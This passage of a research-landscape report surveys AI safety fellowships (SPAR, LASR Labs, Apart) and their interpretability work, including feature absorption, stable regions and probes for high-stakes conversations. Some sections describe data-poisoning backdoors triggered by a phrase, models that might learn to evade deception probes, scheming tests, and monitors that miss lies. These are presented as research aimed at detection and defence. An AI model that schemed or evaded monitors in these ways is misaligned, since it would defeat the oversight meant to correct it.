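Part of the growth came from new subjects. Policy accounted for over 30 projects in fall 2025, and in spring 2026 SPAR accepted its first 11 biosecurity projects. When it announced the spring round, SPAR put the growth since the fall at about 50%, though going from 80 to 137 is closer to 70%. It also said it had not changed its bar for mentors, but the average mentor could still be weaker than before.

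SPAR also recruited mentors for a fall 2026 round, with a deadline of 17 July. If it kept to the previous year's calendar, that round is now in its last weeks. It is unclear how many projects or participants it has, and therefore whether the growth has continued.

### Interpretability's share of the list

SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and 19 of them, or about 14%, had the tag "mechanistic interpretability". The first Berkeley round had at least three interpretability projects out of eleven, so the number of these projects has grown about sixfold while their share of the program has roughly halved.

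In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg suggests reading such lists as bets on what the next researchers should work on. That reading suits SPAR's list better than most because no central committee picks the topics, and a mentor who offers an interpretability project commits their own unpaid hours to it.

The tags only roughly match the projects' content. Six other projects had the tag "developmental interpretability", the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training, but two of them were about getting identical results from a model on different machines. Uzay Macar's project on models that reason in numbers instead of words aimed to develop interpretability methods, but its only tag was "chain of thought".

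The mentors of the 19 projects included Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley, and researchers at several other universities and Apollo Research. Six projects came from mentors who listed themselves as independent, and none came from mentors who listed Google DeepMind, the first organisation SPAR named when it announced where its mentors worked. SPAR's growth is good evidence that researchers will mentor when they get help in return, but its interpretability projects have not relied on the largest labs.

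### Agents that explain circuits

Lange's earlier SPAR team built AI agents that explain individual features of a language model. The usual way to explain a feature is to collect passages in which it is highly active, guess what they have in common, and check whether the guess predicts the feature's activity in new passages. This is tedious, and a model can have hundreds of thousands of features, so it makes sense to automate the work.

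For spring 2026, Lange proposed moving from features to circuits. The agents would read attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. Researchers often build these graphs using a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates part of the model's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations. Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature adds to the others.

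Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph might lead from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". In a real graph, that path would be hard to find among thousands of features. The agents would have to find the group of features that matters, describe what it does and suggest an experiment to test the description. Here, they might suggest swapping the Texas features for California ones. If the explanation is right, the model should then answer "Sacramento".

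Circuits are harder to explain than features partly because mistakes add up. If an agent labels each feature correctly nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent, an explanation that depends on ten labels has a 35% chance of getting them all right. An explanation with wrong labels may still read well, which is why the experiments are important. The transcoder also copies the model imperfectly, and anything it fails to reproduce can be missing from the explanation. This is similar to the SAE errors that the AI Safety Camp team studied in 2025.

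Sriram Balasubramanian of the University of Maryland offered a similar project with a more practical aim. The agents would read circuits to detect unsafe behaviour in a running model and suggest ways to stop it. Speed matters much more here because a researcher can wait an hour for a good explanation, but a monitor that took an hour to check each chatbot answer would be too slow.

### Does a prompt give a model new beliefs?

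Xavier Poncini works at Simplex, a research organisation that studies how networks represent what they have inferred about the world. Poncini's project starts from a finding about small transformers trained on hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between unobserved states and emit a symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer must track how likely each state is.

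A machine has two states, A and B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and after each symbol it has a 10% chance of switching states. An observer starts by giving A a 50% chance. After one 1, and allowing for a possible switch, this rises to about 75%. A second 1 raises it to about 85%. If the first symbol had been a 0, the chance would have fallen to about 19%.

The general rule is b′ = bT / s, where b is the list of probabilities before the new symbol and b′ is the list after it. T is a table for the symbol that appeared. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, starting in state i, prints that symbol and moves to state j. The number s is the sum of the entries in bT, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

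With three hidden states, each belief is a point inside a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs an observer can actually reach form a pattern in the triangle, sometimes a very intricate one. Small transformers trained on such processes have a matching pattern in their activations, which researchers call belief geometry.

Poncini asked whether the same thing happens in a full-size language model that has had no training on the process and sees only the process's output in a prompt. The plan was to look for the pattern with linear probes, which would have to predict probabilities instead of sorting activations into categories.

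A positive result would go further than the one Ivanitskiy and colleagues found for mazes. They trained their transformers only on mazes, so it was natural for those models to develop an internal map. A general language model would have to form its representation of the hidden process while processing its input.

It would also be easy to mistake a pattern the probe creates for one the model computes. In the two-state example, a high belief in A mostly means that many recent symbols were 1s. A large model's activations contain a lot of information about recent symbols, and a probe could combine it into something close to the right belief even if the model never does. One safeguard is to train a second probe on the same activations to predict beliefs about a different process. If both probes work equally well, the result is little evidence of what the model has inferred.

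### Traces of poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, someone slips harmful examples into the data that a model learns from. The model may then behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase. Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch the attack unless the tester happens to use that phrase. Andrew Draganov, a postdoctoral researcher also affiliated with LASR Labs, asked whether such attacks leave consistent, recognisable marks inside a model.

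A straightforward way to find out is to train some models on clean data and others on data poisoned in known ways, then look for internal differences between the two groups. The main test is whether those differences also appear in models poisoned by attacks not used in the search. If each attack changes the model differently, a detector built from known attacks will miss new ones.

Studying this takes a lot of compute because each example is an entire model. A researcher training a probe to recognise true sentences can collect thousands of sentences in an afternoon, but to get a hundred examples of poisoned models, the team would have to train a hundred models. It would probably have to use small models or fine-tune existing ones only briefly.

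Even a good detector could be hard to use. Suppose one model in a thousand is poisoned, and the detector correctly classifies 99% of poisoned models and 99% of clean ones. Only about 9% of the models it flags would actually be poisoned. The detector would still be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

### Signals that behaviour does not reveal

Several other mentors wanted to find warning signs that don't appear in what a model writes. Rohan Gupta's project was about whether models can hide their thoughts from probes. AI Safety Camp's 2025 result on deception probes is less reassuring if a model can learn to evade them. If developers penalise a model during training whenever a deception probe goes off, the model might stop deceiving people, or it might keep deceiving them with activations the probe doesn't recognise. Gupta wanted to know how worried to be about the second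 outcome and whether there are defences against it.

Macar offered a second project that would use probes to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Researchers often do this by choosing a possible next token and calculating how much its score would change if each part of the model changed slightly. This works well for questions such as why the model wrote "Austin", but badly for deception, because no single token expresses it. Macar proposed training a probe for the behaviour and using its score instead. If a is one number in the activations and p is the probe's score, a × ∂p/∂a gives a rough estimate of how much that number contributes. The results depend on what the probe has learned to detect, so one that had learned to recognise nervous wording instead of deception would lead researchers to the parts of the model that produce nervous wording.

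Mia Hopman of Apollo Research was interested in scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Tests for scheming usually sample a model's responses and count the bad ones. If the chance of a scheming response rose fiftyfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 200, a test with 100 responses would still find no scheming about 61% of the time. Hopman proposed measuring the probability that the model gives to scheming responses, which could reveal the increase much earlier. The project had the mechanistic interpretability tag, but that probability describes the model's output, and measuring it doesn't require explaining the model's internal computation.

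### Do most projects lead to papers?

SPAR tells applicants that most projects lead to published papers or preprints co-authored by participants. For fall 2025, this would mean at least 41 of the 80 projects. SPAR supports the claim with a selection of its research, which can't show what share of all projects led to a paper or preprint. Checking the claim would take a complete list of the projects that started, including those that were abandoned, and what each produced.

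The claim is plausible, partly because it is modest. A preprint is a paper that its authors put online without needing a reviewer's approval, so any team that writes up its work properly can have one. Many teams also continue after the three months, which gives slow projects time to finish. The number of preprints would therefore be a better measure of whether teams finish their projects than of how good their research is.

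SPAR's claim that its research has been accepted at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences, is more impressive. But SPAR doesn't say whether the work was accepted at the main conferences or at their workshops, which are easier to get into. It also doesn't say how much of the accepted work was on interpretability.

A list of papers would also leave out some useful work. The agents that Lange's first team built gave the next project a starting point, and would have done so with or without a published paper.

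## LASR Labs, where full-time teams in one office write one paper

Each LASR Labs team has one supervisor and 12 weeks to write a paper, which is the purpose of the program. LASR Labs contrasts this focus with programs built around individual mentoring or open-ended exploration.

The argument for requiring a paper is that it makes newcomers do the parts of research they would otherwise skip. Someone exploring a model alone can stop when a graph looks interesting, but to write a paper they have to decide what would count as an answer, rule out more mundane explanations, and convince a reviewer who doesn't know them. Participants also leave with a paper they can show employers.

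The rest of the format makes that pace possible. Teammates in the same room can look at a strange result together on the day it appears, while a remote team may wait for its weekly call. The stipend lets participants work full time on the project without another job. LASR's staff manage the teams, which should leave the supervisor more time for research.

All this is expensive. Four stipends of £11,000 each, the amount LASR paid through summer 2026, come to about $55,000, nearly what AI Safety Camp needed to run a whole edition without stipends. The deadline also favours questions with quick answers, and a team that realises in week eight that its question was poor will be tempted to write the paper anyway. A joint paper is better evidence about the team than about any one member, and on LASR's best-known paper four people share equal credit.

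### Thirteen weeks in London

Participants spend the first week, which LASR calls week 0, learning about and criticising a handful of possible projects. LASR considers choosing between projects a research skill in its own right, because two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance. At the end of the week, participants give their preferences and staff match them into teams.

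SPAR's mentors choose people for a particular project, while LASR admits people first and lets them learn about the projects afterwards.

Over the next 12 weeks, the staff run workshops on writing, engineering and research, bring in speakers, coach participants on their careers and help them keep to their plans. They now also teach participants to automate parts of their research. LASR Labs ran its summer 2026 round from 20 July to 16 October.

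Supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and several universities. Some are former participants, including Felix Hofstätter, who took part in 2023 and has since supervised a team while at Apollo. Nandi Schoots supervised the 2023 team with the truth probe, and Stefan Heimersheim has supervised several rounds. Both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a broad review of the field.

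Part of the money came from a £230,010 Open Philanthropy grant, recorded in *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*. The grant would pay for about 21 stipends of £11,000, with nothing left for rent or staff.

### What changed after AI Safety Hub Labs

Full-time work was still optional for the 22 participants in 2023, and there was no money for stipends. AI Safety Hub did not mention a shared office in its account of that summer, so it is unclear whether any of the groups worked in the same place.

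LASR Labs moved to full-time work in the London office in 2024, when the program still ran for 12 weeks. It lengthened the next round to 13 weeks, and Erin Robertson (2024), who works for LASR, advertised that round to a mailing list for women in machine learning as paying £11,000 per person. LASR has since gone from one round a year to two.

The program's purpose also changed. AI Safety Hub wrote that it originally wanted to get people started in AI safety research, and that the quality of the papers had been a pleasant surprise. LASR now describes itself as "built for research output". But the 2023 groups were already aiming to write a paper in the style of a machine learning conference. That goal came before the office, the stipend and the compulsory full-time hours, so whatever the 2023 groups achieved is stronger evidence for the goal of writing a paper than for those later changes.

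### The publication record

| Round | Workshops | Main conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Three papers at NeurIPS | Apparently one at ICLR |
| Summer 2024 | All five papers at NeurIPS | One of the five at NeurIPS, a year later |
| Spring 2025 | At least one paper, at ICML | Half of the papers at NeurIPS, probably two of four |

ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML are among the largest machine learning conferences. LASR doesn't always distinguish papers at these conferences from papers at their workshops in its announcements. LASR Labs reported that four of the five groups in 2023 had papers at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR. AI Safety Hub initially counted three workshop papers and two papers still under review, so the fourth paper was probably the one at ICLR.

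LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five of its papers from 2024. Three were on interpretability. The same four participants wrote two of the papers, so the five papers don't represent five separate teams.

LASR reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 round, and in the same sentence mentions an oral presentation, a talk slot that conferences give to a small share of accepted papers. The oral went to *A is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), which came from the 2024 round, not the spring 2025 one. NeurIPS scheduled the talk for 4 December 2025. LASR counts three main-conference papers at NeurIPS that year, including the oral, so at most two can have come from the spring round. If two did, and they were half, that round produced four papers.

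The absorption paper also shows how much a team can do in twelve weeks. The program produced a good workshop paper, and more work after the program made it one of the main conference's featured papers. An early version, *A is for Absorption* with "Spelling Tasks" still in its subtitle, was a case study that offered an explanation for its main result without proving it. The conference version added a proof and experiments on artificial data.

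### Why a feature for "starts with S" can miss "short"

In a LASR project, Chanin and colleagues studied how far a researcher can trust the meaning of an SAE feature. They chose spelling as a test because the right answer is always clear. They showed Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters, using the activations at that word. Then they searched Google DeepMind's SAEs for this model to find the feature that lined up best with each probe.

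Such features exist, and they look convincing. In one SAE, feature 6510 fires on many words that begin with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean it fires on every S word and nothing else. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly.

Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, so a researcher would probably label it "the word *short*". Its direction also contains a little of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0). But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much "starts with S" to the activations as feature 6510 would have.

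The team then checked whether the model uses this component. They set feature 1085 to zero and measured how far the model's score for "S" fell compared with its average score for the other 25 letters. No other feature had nearly as large an effect. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero had little effect, so the feature for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

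Absorption follows from how SAEs are trained. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE can represent this activation with two features, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. It can also use a single feature that points along the sum, at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both options reproduce the activation perfectly, but training penalises total strength, so it favours the single feature. The S feature is still needed for "snake" and "sand", but it no longer fires on "short".

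This works only because "short" never occurs without its S. If it did, the combined feature would add an S that wasn't there. The team confirmed the explanation on artificial activations made from four known features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the four were independent, a small SAE recovered all of them. When the team made one of the rare features appear only together with the common one, the SAE's feature for the common one stopped activating whenever the rare one was present, and so missed a fifth of its cases. The SAE still recovered the two features that remained independent as cleanly as before.

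To measure absorption in real SAEs, the team looked for words that the probe got right but that the letter's own features missed. A letter can have more than one feature of its own. One SAE had separate features for "L" and "l", for example, which is harmless because both are easy to recognise. A missed word counted as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the spelling and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The measure is then

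absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

Every SAE the researchers tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the test misses words where several features share the absorption or where the main feature fires only weakly. The researchers also chose the test's thresholds by inspecting examples. The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

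Changing the sparsity or width of the SAEs didn't solve the problem, and none of them matched the linear probes. Sparser SAEs, which use fewer features at a time, had more absorption, and so did wider ones, which have more features in total. A wider SAE has room for more specific features, each of which can absorb a more general one. In less sparse SAEs, though, the letter features fired on many words that began with other letters.

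Researchers who interpret a feature from the passages where it is most active would never notice that it doesn't fire on "short", and neither would an AI agent working from the same passages. This hardly matters for spelling. But suppose a company monitors a chatbot with a feature that seems to mean "lying", and a narrower feature for lying about medical doses has absorbed part of it. The monitor would look reliable in general but miss lies about medical doses.

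Absorption could still affect a concept like deception, even though few concepts imply another as strictly as "short" implies S. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post, reports that absorption also happens when two features only usually occur together, if the sparsity penalty is strong enough. The post also describes a remedy that works on artificial data, which is to make the SAE use the same direction to detect a feature and to write it back. An absorbing feature can't do that, because it has to detect "short" but write both "short" and S.

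### How far can an activation move before the output changes?

Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, supervised a 2024 team that studied how sensitive a language model is to small changes in its activations. The team worked on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. As the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains, a layer doesn't replace this list. It adds to it twice:

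new x = x + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

The feed-forward part, unlike attention, processes each token separately. Anything that alters the stream early on can therefore affect every later layer.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), the researchers, who credit the LASR program, moved gradually from one activation to another. They took two prompts that differ in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's top prediction after the first is "quiet", and after the second it is "a". Call the activations at the last word, just after the first layer, A and B. The team ran the first prompt but replaced A with

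A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.3, for example, the activation is 70% A and 30% B. For each value they measured how far the model's final activations had moved from where they started.

For these two prompts, the output barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then barely changed again. If the model had responded in proportion, the output would have changed steadily throughout. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, inside which the model gives nearly the same output, with sharp boundaries between them. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed in nearly a straight line, with no jump, which they took to mean that the two prompts lie in the same region.

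They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated snippets from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with between half a billion and seven billion parameters. Untrained models had no regions, and their output changed almost in proportion. The jumps became sharper as training went on and were sharper in larger models. So models learn the regions in training, and the transformer design alone doesn't produce them.

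The regions are also surprisingly large. Theorists often divide a network's activations into polytopes, zones where every internal switch keeps its setting and the network behaves like one linear formula. On a path that crossed just one boundary between stable regions, the team counted hundreds or thousands of switches changing, so counting polytopes would greatly overstate how many different things the model is doing.

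The evidence that the regions follow *meaning* is weaker. Janiak and colleagues support this claim with the book snippets, where the pairs with the flattest curves always shared their last word and the pairs with the sharpest jumps never did. But in one of the flat pairs, one snippet is about scratched varnish and the other is about producing something, and they share only their last word, "the". After a single layer, an activation may still mostly reflect the word at that position. In one model the team also tried the seventh layer, where the jump was smoother but still clear.

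The straight lines for similar prompts are also ambiguous. The team divided each curve by its own final value, so every curve ends at 1 whether the output changed a lot or a little. A straight line shows that the output didn't jump, but not how much it changed.

They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, the model in which Chanin and colleagues studied absorption. Gemma was also the exception in the AI Safety Camp study of punctuation.

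Stable regions could complicate experiments in which researchers change a feature and watch the output. If the activation is deep inside a region, a small change won't affect the output, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the feature is unused. The same change near a boundary could make the feature look crucial.

The four LASR participants on this team also wrote *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* with Heimersheim. They built artificial activations by adding up SAE features and compared how the model responded to these and to real activations. Activations made from random features didn't behave like real ones. The model's response also depended on which features occur together and how their directions relate, so a list of features doesn't fully describe an activation.

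### Cheap probes for high-stakes conversations

By 2025, some LASR teams were using simpler tools on larger models. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe could detect conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a chatbot's mistake might do serious harm. They did the work for LASR under Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, and it is one of the round's papers in the NeurIPS main conference. McKenzie also presented it in July 2025 at an ICML workshop on actionable interpretability.

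Like AI Safety Camp's deception probes, these probes are attractive because they need little compute, and a company may have millions of conversations to check. The team trained them on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, a model about 30 times the size of the Gemma model in the absorption study. GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 short texts. The team removed texts that gave the answer away with words such as "trivial", so that the probes couldn't just learn a list of keywords.

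A conversation has many tokens, and a probe has to reduce them to one score. Using only the last token worked badly. The best methods used every token, either averaging them or learning which to weight more heavily. This makes sense because a question like "should I double it?" is only alarming if an earlier message mentioned insulin.

On six outside datasets, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well but used roughly a million times as much compute. With 32 labelled examples of the kind of conversation it would be used on, the probe's average rose to 0.94. With 256, it passed 0.97 and beat all the language models, including Llama-3.3-70B itself.

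Probes are weaker when false alarms have to be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. The team therefore suggested having the probe score every conversation and a language model check those with scores closest to the median. With 1,000 conversations and enough money to check 100, the model would read those ranked from about 451st to 550th. The combination did better than either method alone for the same cost.

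The choice of the median depends on the test data, half of which was high-stakes. If only one real conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, the one in the middle of the ranking will be plainly harmless and the doubtful cases will be near the top, so a company would have to move the window toward them. The team also left ambiguous conversations out of its tests, which made the tests easier than real use. The probe also makes some obvious mistakes, such as treating a food delivery that arrived through an emergency exit as high-stakes.

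Unlike the 2024 papers, this one gives companies something they could install, but it doesn't explain how the model represents danger.

### How the standing of sparse autoencoders has changed

Absorption is hard to fix through better training because it comes from the sparsity penalty, the part of SAE training that was supposed to make features understandable. When Chanin and colleagues began, many researchers hoped that SAEs would give them a dictionary of a model's concepts and that better training would fix the remaining errors. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction (ft. absorption)*, a post from a MATS project, also shows mathematically that absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, and discusses why this makes SAEs less trustworthy for safety work.

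Disappointing practical results did at least as much damage. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma SAEs, announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Ordinary linear probes had done better than SAEs at recognising harmful requests. Researchers now have to weigh SAEs against probes whenever they already know what they are looking for. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), for instance, tests ordinary linear probes alongside probes that use only a few selected SAE features.

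Other researchers question the assumption that a model's concepts are separate directions that add up. The days of the week can lie around a circle in a model's activations, and an SAE tends to cut such a circle into several features that look unrelated. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines this problem with curved shapes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that SAEs also break up what belongs together in image models, because they treat features as independent.

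*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both SAEs and linear probes fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, and recommends sparse coding instead. An SAE learns one quick rule for turning any activation into features, while sparse coding searches for the best set of features for each activation separately. The search is slower, and it wouldn't fix absorption by itself, because using one feature for "short" is still sparser than using two.

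Some researchers have moved to other methods. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published work by Bushnaq and others on interpreting a language model's parameters, the fixed numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. Bushnaq had worked on modularity at AI Safety Camp in 2022. Other researchers train networks to describe activations directly in ordinary sentences.

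SAEs are still widely used, including outside research. In October 2025, Goodfire reported that the Japanese company Rakuten was using probes built on SAE features to find personal information in text. SAEs are also still useful for looking for things nobody thought to train a probe for. Finding a feature for something unexpected is a real discovery, even if the feature misses some cases. Not finding one is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because a feature with a different name may represent it.

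## Apart Research, where a weekend hackathon is the entrance test

Apart selects its fellows through weekend hackathons, which it calls sprints, rather than an application form. Anyone can enter, and the teams with the most promising projects get help turning them into papers.

The argument for this is that a CV is a poor guide to whether someone can do research. A physicist with ten years' experience may have nothing about AI safety on their CV, and someone who has taken every introductory course may never have designed an experiment. A weekend's work is direct, if limited, evidence of research ability. It also takes little time, so someone with a job can try a sprint between Friday and Sunday. When answering questions about its finances in 2025, Apart Research said its hackathons got people into research topics "without CV discrimination".

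The format also reduces the need for outside mentors. SPAR can offer a project only if a researcher volunteers to run it, but Apart supports its teams mainly through research project managers. Apart Research says it can therefore start a program on a new topic within weeks, even where few people could mentor it. However, a team without a close mentor may spend months on a question that someone else has already answered.

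The weekend format also favors people who work fast. Someone who already knows the software can finish an experiment by Sunday, while a more careful researcher may still be deciding what to measure. And because AI agents can now write much of the code and the report, judges can probably learn less about a team from a polished entry than they could in 2022. Apart gets more evidence in the later stages, but only about the teams that reach them.

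### From a weekend to a fellowship

Each sprint has a theme. The next one runs online from 11 to 13 December 2026 and is about distinguishing AI agents that act on their own from those steered by a human. According to Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), entry is free, there is $8,000 in cash prizes, and selected teams will continue to the fellowship. Each team must submit a written report by the end of Sunday.

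The judges have to work quickly. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging a September sprint on responding to AI incidents, which had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Under the instructions, judges had 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback. At that pace, reading every entry once would take roughly 80 to 120 hours.

Schipper judged eight reports, seven of them in one long evening, and used a script to check for changes in standards. It showed that Schipper had become more lenient by three quarters of a level. This wouldn't matter much for an outstanding or hopeless entry, but if other judges drift as much, a team near the cut-off may get through partly because of when a judge reached its report.

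Successful teams then enter the Studio, which Apart added in late 2024 to make better use of its staff's time. Apart's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes two steps. The team first spends about two weeks turning its hackathon entry into something worth sharing, such as a blog post. It can then spend about four weeks writing a formal research proposal, which may also serve as a grant application. Participants run their own projects, book feedback sessions when they want them, and fill in a short progress form every week. If Apart turns down a team's proposal, it sometimes still invites reliable members to join another team.

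According to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart usually invites the top 5–20% of projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants go on to the fellowship. For a sprint with 234 entries, that would mean 12 to 47 projects in the Studio and roughly 5 to 19 in the fellowship.

The fellowship is remote and lasts 12 to 24 weeks. Participants work at least 10 hours a week, with more before submission deadlines. A research project manager keeps each team organised, and Apart helps with engineering, computing, grant applications and publication. The participants are the lead authors of any paper. By default there is no stipend, although around the end of 2023 Apart hoped to pay 30 fellows $1,000 each. Most participants have jobs, and the median participant has 4.3 years of professional experience.

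In December 2025 Apart introduced a second kind of fellowship, in which a partner organisation sets the research question and provides the mentor, much as in SPAR. These fellowships last about 16 weeks, and some recruit people directly, so a hackathon is no longer the only way in. The Studio may also have changed, since Apart Research's *About*, from around October 2026, mentions only sprints and fellowships.

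### Participants, events and papers

Apart has published several sets of totals:

| Date | Participants | Events | Projects submitted | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2023 | 1,248 | 19 | 209 | 3 at conferences or workshops |
| Mid-2025 | 3,500+ | 42 | 485 | 22 peer-reviewed |
| November 2025 | 5,000+ | 45 | 485 | 22 peer-reviewed |
| Early 2026 | 6,000+ | 55 | Not given | 22 peer-reviewed |
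| About October 2026 | 8,700+ | 50+ | 1,700+ | 60+ "publications" |

Some of these numbers were probably out of date when Apart used them. It reported 485 projects in both mid-2025 and November 2025, although it had held three more events in between. Its participant totals for the same 42 events also differ, with 3,000 on *From Idea to Impact*, an older home page, and more than 3,500 in a fundraising appeal. It is unclear whether Apart counts everyone who signs up or only those who submit something, which makes a big difference for a free online event.

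Apart's count rose from 22 papers to more than 60 publications within a year, but its output may not have tripled, because Apart also changed what it was counting and a publication doesn't have to be peer-reviewed. The growth in projects is easier to believe, because the September sprint alone produced 234.

Up to 2025, there was about one peer-reviewed paper for every 22 hackathon reports. Apart describes its stages as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit", and thinks that someone who leaves after a weekend has still gained some research experience. The fellowship is much smaller than the hackathons. Apart reported that it grew from 17 to 35 fellows between the first and third quarters of 2024, and it had supported 105 people in total by mid-2025.

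Apart's most prominent paper, *DarkBench*, is about evaluation, not interpretability. It tests chatbots for manipulative design, such as flattering users or steering them towards the developer's own products. It earned an oral presentation at ICLR in 2025. Apart says this put it in the top 1.8% of accepted papers, but 1.8% was the share of submitted papers that got an oral.

### The 2025 funding crisis

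At the start of 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $161,280 for monthly hackathons, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. A few months later, Apart Research warned that its money would run out in June. It had raised about $680,000 over the previous 12 months and wanted $954,800 for the next 12, including $691,200 to pay eight staff. With only $120,000, it would have had to cut staff and stop all its programs.

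In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a supporter who had given about $300 the previous December asked whether Apart had hired too fast without building up savings.

Apart partly conceded the point in its reply. Its income had risen every year from 2022 to 2024, and it had expanded on the assumption that this would continue. It had also been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected the application. Apart said that the person assessing its application had rated it second among all their applications, but that the fund was short of money. Apart thought it should have monitored its funders' finances more closely and spent more time with funders in London and San Francisco.

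Restricted grants for particular research projects were fairly easy to get. General funding for the organisation was much harder to find and depended mostly on the same three funders that AI Safety Camp had approached. A program that mainly trains people is hard to present to a funder as a single research project.

Apart survived, but in November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number it had budgeted for. It said it had more qualified applicants than it could support. It put the average cost at about $12,500 for a hackathon of 300 or more people, $1,000 for each Studio participant and $5,000 for each fellow. A hackathon therefore costs at most about $42 per person, and a fellow costs a little over a third of the £11,000 stipend LASR used to pay each participant.

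During the fundraiser, Apart Research explained that Esben Kran, who had run the organisation, had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive while building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, then a research engineer, is now chief executive.

The organisation seems to be in better shape in 2026. It lists eight staff and is hiring, and its sprints have several sponsors, though its current budget doesn't appear to be public. Four of the staff are research scientists or evaluation engineers, and two have job titles tied to the sprints or the fellowship. Its own research is now mainly about harmful manipulation by AI systems.

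Interpretability was much more central in the early years. Apart Research's *Impactful AI safety research* lists 13 papers from May 2023 to November 2024, eight of them on interpretability. Apart attributes this early focus to its former research director, Fazl Barez, who co-wrote all eight.

### One neuron for "an"

A language model writes one token at a time, so it must choose between "a" and "an" before writing the next word. At an Apart hackathon in early 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo tried to find out how GPT-2 chooses.

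They had trouble even finding a suitable prompt, because GPT-2 rarely ranks "an" first. They gave up on the smallest version and moved to GPT-2 Large, which still predicts "an" less often than it should.

In *We Discovered An Neuron*, Neo described the method, called activation patching. Suppose one prompt is about picking fruit from an apple tree and another is about a lemon tree. The model should continue the first with "an" and the second with "a". A researcher runs the lemon prompt again, but replaces one neuron's activation with its value from the apple prompt. If the score for "an" rises sharply, that neuron accounts for much of the difference between the model's two predictions.

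GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, each with 5,120 feed-forward neurons, or about 184,000 in total. Miller and Neo found that one of them was largely responsible for predicting the word "an".

The neuron's weights explain why it has this effect. When a feed-forward neuron fires, it adds a fixed direction w to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation a. At the end, the model scores each possible token by how well the stream lines up with that token's own direction u. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the neuron directly adds

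a × (w · u)

to the token's score. For this neuron, w lines up with the direction for "an", so the more strongly it fires, the higher "an" scores. Adding 2 to the score would multiply the odds of "an" against a token with an unchanged score by about seven.

This let Miller and Neo search for similar neurons using only the weights, without inventing a prompt for each one. They found other neurons that each promote one particular token.

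The neuron explains how the model produces "an", but not how it predicts that a word like "apple" is coming. Miller and Neo had wanted to find that out, and they said they still didn't have a full answer. In 2025, the AI Safety Camp team used sparse autoencoders to study a similar question about planning.

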